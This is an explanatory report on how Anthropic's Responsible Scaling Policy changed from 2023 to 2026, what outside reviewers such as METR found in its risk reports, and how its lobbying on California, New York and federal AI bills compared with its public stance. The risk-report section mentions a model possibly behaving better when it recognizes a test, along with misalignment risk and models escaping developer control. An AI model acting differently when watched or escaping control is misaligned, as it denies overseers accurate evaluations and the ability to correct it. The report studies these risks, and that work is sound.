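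The capability thresholds changed too. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a class of autonomy tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In version 2.0, this became a "checkpoint" that led to more tests. To reach the new, much higher threshold for automated AI research, a model had to be able to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or make two years of AI progress in one. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Stein-Perlman pointed out that by the time a company has measured 1,000-fold growth over a year, its progress will be even faster.

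He took back two of his criticisms. At first he disliked that the new security standard replaced specific measures with general aims, but another commenter persuaded him that nobody yet knew which measures would matter most, and that binding a company to particular ones would waste effort.

The other charge was more serious. In testing Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic had described success on its autonomy tasks as a "yellow line", a warning score set below the ASL-3 threshold. Stein-Perlman believed that those tasks were the threshold, and wrote that he would call Anthropic's account a lie if its staff had not seemed genuinely confused. Evan Hubinger told him he had misunderstood the term. A third person then checked the documents and found that the threshold applied to a whole class of tasks, and that the five Anthropic had tested were only a sample. Stein-Perlman apologized and corrected the charge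 wherever he had made it. The person who checked still thought the five tasks made a poor early warning, because they seemed about as hard as the threshold itself.

In the same thread, Stein-Perlman called for outside auditors. Hatfield-Dodds said he knew of nobody who could do the job, so an audit was for now "a fabricated option". Someone from METR, the evaluation group, agreed that METR was short of staff but said the bigger obstacle was whether companies would grant access and share information.

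### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-4 promise

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3, on May 22, 2025. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of the policy. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

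Anthropic called the revision minor, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, doubted that it was. The exclusion now covered any employee with access to "systems that process model weights", which he thought could be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by hacking an employee and using that person's access, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against outsiders. Anthropic argued that amateurs seeking weapons were unlikely to steal a model. Greenblatt answered that others might steal it for its commercial value, and it could then spread to anyone.

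He also asked why Anthropic would lower the standard that week if it could already meet it. He suggested that the company might have been briefly out of compliance, but he also offered innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. Public information does not show which explanation is right. He did not think the immediate danger was great, and he rated most other companies' policies as worse.

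One reply defended last-minute changes in principle, arguing that a company understands a risk better as the risk gets closer and may honestly conclude that less protection is needed. Greenblatt's argument against such changes applies even if they are all sincere. He said that safety policies are useful partly because outsiders can read them in advance and press for better ones, which they can't do if the company changes the text while applying it.

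The release of Opus 4 also set off a dispute over Anthropic's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was meant to ensure that the company never trained a model at one level without knowing how to recognize the next. On the day of the release, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without publicly defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the 2024 rewrite had changed how the levels worked.

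On LessWrong and the EA Forum, Mikhail Samin repeated the charge that Anthropic had quietly dropped the commitment, and he urged people not to work on capabilities there. A commenter replied that this was false, because the policy defined the capabilities that would call for ASL-4 and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for them before release. Samin, who had relied on Lovely's article and a quick look at the table of contents, apologized and retracted the post.

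Lovely added Anthropic's response to his article but did not withdraw the main claim. The 2023 promise had covered both the capability thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds. Anthropic had published the thresholds but no detailed tests. Under the 2024 rewrite, a safety level consists of safeguards, and another commenter asked where the policy set out those for ASL-4. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined".

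Samin was therefore wrong to say that Anthropic had defined nothing, but Anthropic had kept only part of its original promise. The summary of changes on its website did not mention the dropped commitment, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

### Version 3.0 drops the pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed the company to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund called this the policy's most significant update yet.

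Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had led into a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but slower studies did not show that the risk was high. Second, Washington had turned against regulation. Third, the higher safety levels would require security that no company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the think tank RAND said that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

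The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of Anthropic's models.

Holden Karnofsky defended the change at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and started pushing for this revision a month later. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the financial interest this gave him.

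Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well where its goals were ambitious but achievable. It had made Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from teams with other priorities. But the goals for ASL-4 and above were out of reach unless the company paused, possibly for years. This gave staff a reason to argue that each new model fell below the threshold, which distorted their assessment of risk. He also expected a pause by Anthropic alone to make the company "look deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its competitors raise money and recruit. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but doubted that anyone could specify the right conditions for one in advance.

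Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable, but objected to what Anthropic's staff had said about it while it was in force. He wrote that employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP was a binding commitment. Many of these conversations began when he asked about the frontier assurance, and staff would contrast that vague understanding with the RSP, which they said he should hold them to. He said he had also told them that no company could secure its weights against governments and that Anthropic would have to drop the requirement, and they had replied that he didn't understand security.

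His best evidence was an old public exchange in which a critic said the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the commitment, and called the criticism lazy. In 2026 Hubinger said this exchange was irrelevant to the new complaint, because he had been describing the policy's conditions and had never said that Anthropic would not change them. He added that he had always said such policies would work only if they led to regulation, which now looked very unlikely.

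Habryka answered with an analogy in which LessWrong assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. He argued that the user would feel deceived, even if the policy had always allowed changes.

Hubinger is right about the wording of the 2023 policy. But the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and an honest answer needed to include the company's power to change the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), noted that Hubinger had given a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. That suggests Hubinger believed what he was saying, and that some of Anthropic's own staff were also misled about the policy's strength.

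Karnofsky's position was more consistent. His earlier writing on if-then commitments had discussed escape clauses, and Habryka exempted him from the criticism. Since 2024 the RSP had included an escape clause under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because doing so would then add little to the danger. Mowshowitz observed that version 3.0 goes further, since Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without such safeguards.

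### What the risk reports have shown so far

Without a commitment to pause, the policy depends heavily on accurate Risk Reports. Karnofsky conceded that nothing in its text ensures the reports will be good, but hoped outside review would help. Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July, the policy was at version 3.4.

METR has done most of the reviewing and has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticizing the arguments for them. METR (2026) agreed in March that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. It warned that the model might behave better when it recognized a test, and said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

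METR's May review covered the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and badly framed to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

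In its next report in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the 186-page document, the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the misalignment risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve.

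In November METR again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR had seen far more private evidence than for its October review. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

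## Did Anthropic's lobbying match its public position on regulation?

The Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary, but Anthropic's leaders said they wanted legislation to follow it. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate committee that developers should have to test and audit their models at regular points during training, and that a model should meet set standards before release. Critics have judged the company's lobbying against that testimony, starting with its lobbying on a California bill in 2024.

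### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Each developer would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for preventing harms such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The SSP resembled Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) but would have been legally binding. The July 2024 version of the bill required the SSP to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, describe its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state when the company would shut a model down.

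The bill would have let California's attorney general sue over any violation even if nobody had been harmed, which is called pre-harm enforcement. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

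### What Anthropic asked for

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee a letter headed "support if amended". In California's legislature, this means the writer does not yet back a bill but will if lawmakers make the listed changes. Anthropic listed six main changes and nine minor ones, and required all of them in exchange for its support.

Anthropic's most important proposed amendment to SB 1047 would have let the state enforce the law before harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or carry out a safety and security protocol, if it made materially false statements about one, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Each company would decide what its protocol contained. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to prescribe methods. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy,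 and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

In return, Anthropic wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's SSP after a catastrophe. If a poor SSP had contributed to the disaster, the developer could be liable even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic thought developers had a duty that laptop makers do not, because a developer can train a model to refuse to help plan a terrorist attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

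Anthropic saw no need for the Frontier Model Division if the state was no longer setting standards, and the division's officials would have had a vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. It wanted to delete a rule on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models because the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes. It said the customer-identification rule duplicated federal requirements and did not concern developers' own safety practices. It wanted whistleblower protection to cover only false statements about an SSP and failures to follow one, because it feared broader wording would encourage leaks of trade secrets over unrelated matters.

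Anthropic's minor requests included 15 days to report an incident, since a 72-hour deadline might distract the people dealing with it. It also wanted looser rules on reproducible testing, because methods were changing quickly and a training run can last months.

Mikhail Samin, who called Anthropic untrustworthy in late 2025, wrote that the company had opposed all enforcement before harm occurred and any requirement to write a safety and security protocol. He was wrong on both points. But under Anthropic's proposed version of the bill, a company could have written a weak plan, followed it and faced no penalty until a catastrophe was imminent or had happened.

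### Would liability come too late?

The main objection on LessWrong was that liability stops adding deterrence once the damage exceeds what a developer can pay. One commenter gave the example of a developer worth $5 billion. It could pay for $1 billion of damage, so the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful, but $400 billion of damage would bankrupt it many times over. The commenter noted that nuclear operators pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows, and allowed that liability might work for AI if several smaller disasters came well before a huge one.

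Another user suggested compulsory insurance, provided that insurers could price the risk accurately. The objection is strong against a company that itself warns of catastrophes. Amodei partly accepted it a month later, when he listed insurance regulation among the ways to make safety plans effective.

Critics also thought the letter was inconsistent, because Anthropic said nobody yet knew what a good SSP looked like but wanted liability to depend on how good a company's SSP was. The two positions are compatible, since courts often decide after an accident whether somebody took reasonable care by the standards of the time, and those standards might have become clearer by then. But a developer needs to know the standard beforehand to prevent the accident.

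A LessWrong user who went through the requests one by one doubted that courts would judge SSPs better than the proposed agency, because judges would be harder for industry to capture but would have no technical expertise. The user also found it odd that a company might forbid staff from telling the attorney general about a model they reasonably believed to be dangerous. But the user agreed that the pricing rule should be removed, and was unsure whether the bill would do more good than harm overall.

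### The August letter and the veto

Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had met Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). On August 21, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a second letter, signed by Amodei. He described the new bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

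| Anthropic's request in July | The bill in August, by Amodei's account |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
| Make SSP quality count towards liability | In the bill |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Gone, though another agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete the pricing rule | Absent from his list of remaining problems |
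| Delete the customer-identification rule | Unchanged |
| Narrow whistleblower protection | Unchanged |
| Extend the 72-hour reporting deadline | Unchanged |

Samin thought "halfway" was misleading. By his count, lawmakers had fully met five of Anthropic's nine requests, partly met three, and refused only the longer reporting deadline. But the July letter contained 15 requests, and Amodei named three that lawmakers had not addressed. The bill the legislature passed still had both the customer-identification rule and the 72-hour deadline. "Halfway" was slightly grudging but defensible, though Samin is right that Anthropic gained a great deal, including most of what it wanted on pre-harm enforcement, which mattered more to it than the rest.

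Some forum users liked the August letter. One welcomed its clarity and thought the worry about overeager enforcement was fair, but wished Anthropic had endorsed the bill and suspected that commercial interests had influenced the letter. Another user could not see how a company that expected serious misuse within one to three years could resist giving the state more power to prevent it. Someone replied that Anthropic might think such dangers called for federal security agencies, which a state office could not replace. Readers also noticed that Amodei discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons but not misaligned AI. Anthropic's July letter, though, had mentioned systems acting "autonomously in destructive ways".

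People still disagree about whether the August letter amounted to support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) treated it as support, as did Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous sources who supported the bill. Samin answered that the California governor's staff count a letter as support only if its subject line states that position. Anthropic evidently knew this convention, because the heading of its July letter included "support if amended". The August heading listed only the bill's number and author, and Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill.

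In the letter, Anthropic therefore assessed the bill favourably but did not formally endorse it. This did not break its July promise, which applied only if lawmakers accepted every amendment. Samin suspected that the ambiguity was useful to the company because it could tell Amazon that it had not supported the bill and tell its own staff that it had, but he did not show that it did either.

Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would win over opponents, but House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who acknowledged the improvements on August 19, still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct". The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. Anthropic had not made this objection, and in July had wanted the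 state to be able to raise the size threshold, which would have exempted more models. A clear endorsement from Anthropic might have helped the bill, but nothing in Newsom's stated reason suggests that the company's reservations led to the veto.

### Claims about Amazon and private lobbying

Samin's most damaging allegations rely on unnamed sources. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders first told staff that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible, moved to "support if amended" only after employees objected, and kept trying to kill the bill afterwards.

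Critics argued publicly that Anthropic's amendments would give many legislative committees another chance to block the bill, because the changes fell within those committees' remits. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called this "a cynical procedural move straight out of Big Tech's playbook". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety, and that the existing text could "blunt America's competitive edge". The bill survived, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic intended the amendments to block it.

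The Amazon claim concerns the customer-identification rule, which would have burdened cloud providers such as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, but hardly affected Anthropic. Samin said Anthropic lobbied very hard against the rule for that reason. The motive is plausible, but the July letter gave other reasons: the rule duplicated federal requirements, fell outside developer safety and would do little to prevent catastrophes. In August Amodei listed it only under "miscellaneous other issues". The LessWrong user who reviewed the July requests was also willing to drop the rule, if the federal requirements were really equivalent and the next president could not simply repeal them.

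Another forum critic reported hearing from people in Washington and the EU that Anthropic was more hostile to regulation in private than in public. Those people declined the critic's request to go on the record. Their accounts agree with Samin's, but outsiders can't tell whether the two critics spoke to the same people. The LessWrong post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* made a complaint that anyone could check, that Anthropic had joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047. Companies often disagree with their trade groups on particular bills, but their fees still help pay for the lobbying.

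### New York and Brussels

In 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. According to the New York State Senate's summary, the act required the largest AI companies to adopt safety protocols for severe risks. As passed, it also barred them from releasing models that create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", Transformer reported in *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who speaks for it on policy, said some definitions in New York's RAISE Act were too broad or unclear. He warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for final training runs, and that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations.

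Bores had the stronger argument. Clark could reasonably object to the definitions, but a company that spends $100 million on training is not small in any ordinary sense. Amodei later cited such exemptions to defend Anthropic's record. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in August 2026 that the company tried "very hard" to write proposals that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller rivals an advantage. Samin called Clark's remark a lie, which is harder to establish because it depends on what Clark believed about how the law would work.

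Clark's explanation was that Anthropic would prefer a single national rule and would engage with state bills until there was one, but that those bills should be limited to transparency requirements. The company's relations with Bores seem to have improved since. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a political group opposed to him told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funds had spent millions to support him. The accusation came from an opponent, but it would be a strange one to make if Anthropic were determined to stop laws like his.

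The evidence about Europe is weaker. Samin reported that unnamed policymakers and nonprofit staff had heard Anthropic's representatives argue privately against making policies like the RSP compulsory. He also reported that in May 2025 somebody warned Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust of a plan to join other companies in weakening or killing the EU's code of practice for advanced AI. The warning is weak evidence that the plan existed. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the finished code.

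### The moratorium and SB 53

Anthropic's record looks best on the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress attached a ten-year moratorium to President Trump's main budget bill. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill, and that this had irritated White House officials. The report relies on anonymous sources, as Samin's does, so readers who give weight to Samin's sources should give some to Albergotti's. Amodei then publicly opposed the moratorium in a June essay for the New York Times, which CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarized. The Senate removed the moratorium from the bill in July.

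Samin had also heard from an unnamed source that in December 2024 Clark pressed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. A commenter thought the claim was impossible to assess without knowing whether Clark was only responding to a plan Obernolte already had. Even if the claim is true, a company can consistently want one national standard and oppose a ban on state laws that puts nothing in their place.

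Samin's better point is about the June essay itself and doesn't depend on an anonymous source. Amodei wrote that state and federal rules should focus narrowly on transparency. That would rule out the compulsory audits he had recommended to the Senate two years earlier, so his public position had become weaker.

In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety bill, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. The bill required large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them or pay penalties, and report serious incidents within 15 days, the same period Anthropic had sought in 2024. Its whistleblower protection went further than Anthropic had wanted in 2024 by also covering specific and substantial dangers to the public.

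SB 53 was also weaker than SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, described how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. In August 2024 Amodei had said it was essential to combine transparency with harder incentives, since companies could otherwise "declare very weak safety and security practices". SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks but does little about weak frameworks. Anthropic had also become harsher about SB 1047. When it endorsed SB 53, it complained of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates", although Amodei had told Newsom that each company could decide the details of its SSP.

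The White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted him blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy". According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Anthropic answered that it preferred a federal law and had backed California's because Congress was too slow.

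### The leaked federal bill

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). That month, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would examine each developer, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

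Anthropic had also used the word "imminent" in its first SB 1047 letter. But two years earlier, in 2024, Amodei had justified light-touch regulation on the grounds that the field was immature, and had suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He also argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model, and cited Bores among other critics.

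Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*) answered that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company is asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for negotiation. Anthropic told Stanciuc (2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*) that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

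Amodei went further after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. On November 30 he published five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). A week later he defended the company's whole record in a long reply to a critic, translated in the Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). He said Anthropic had always sought the strictest rules politically achievable, and that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had attacked it for this. He conceded that the October draft's clause on state laws was too broad, and that the company should not have presented the draft as a seemingly complete bill.

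In the same reply, Amodei committed Anthropic to supporting compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with access like that of employees, a waiting period to slow AI systems that improve their own successors, and powers to delay or block a release on safety grounds. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. These positions are close to what he told the Senate in 2023 and go well beyond what Anthropic asked of California in 2024.
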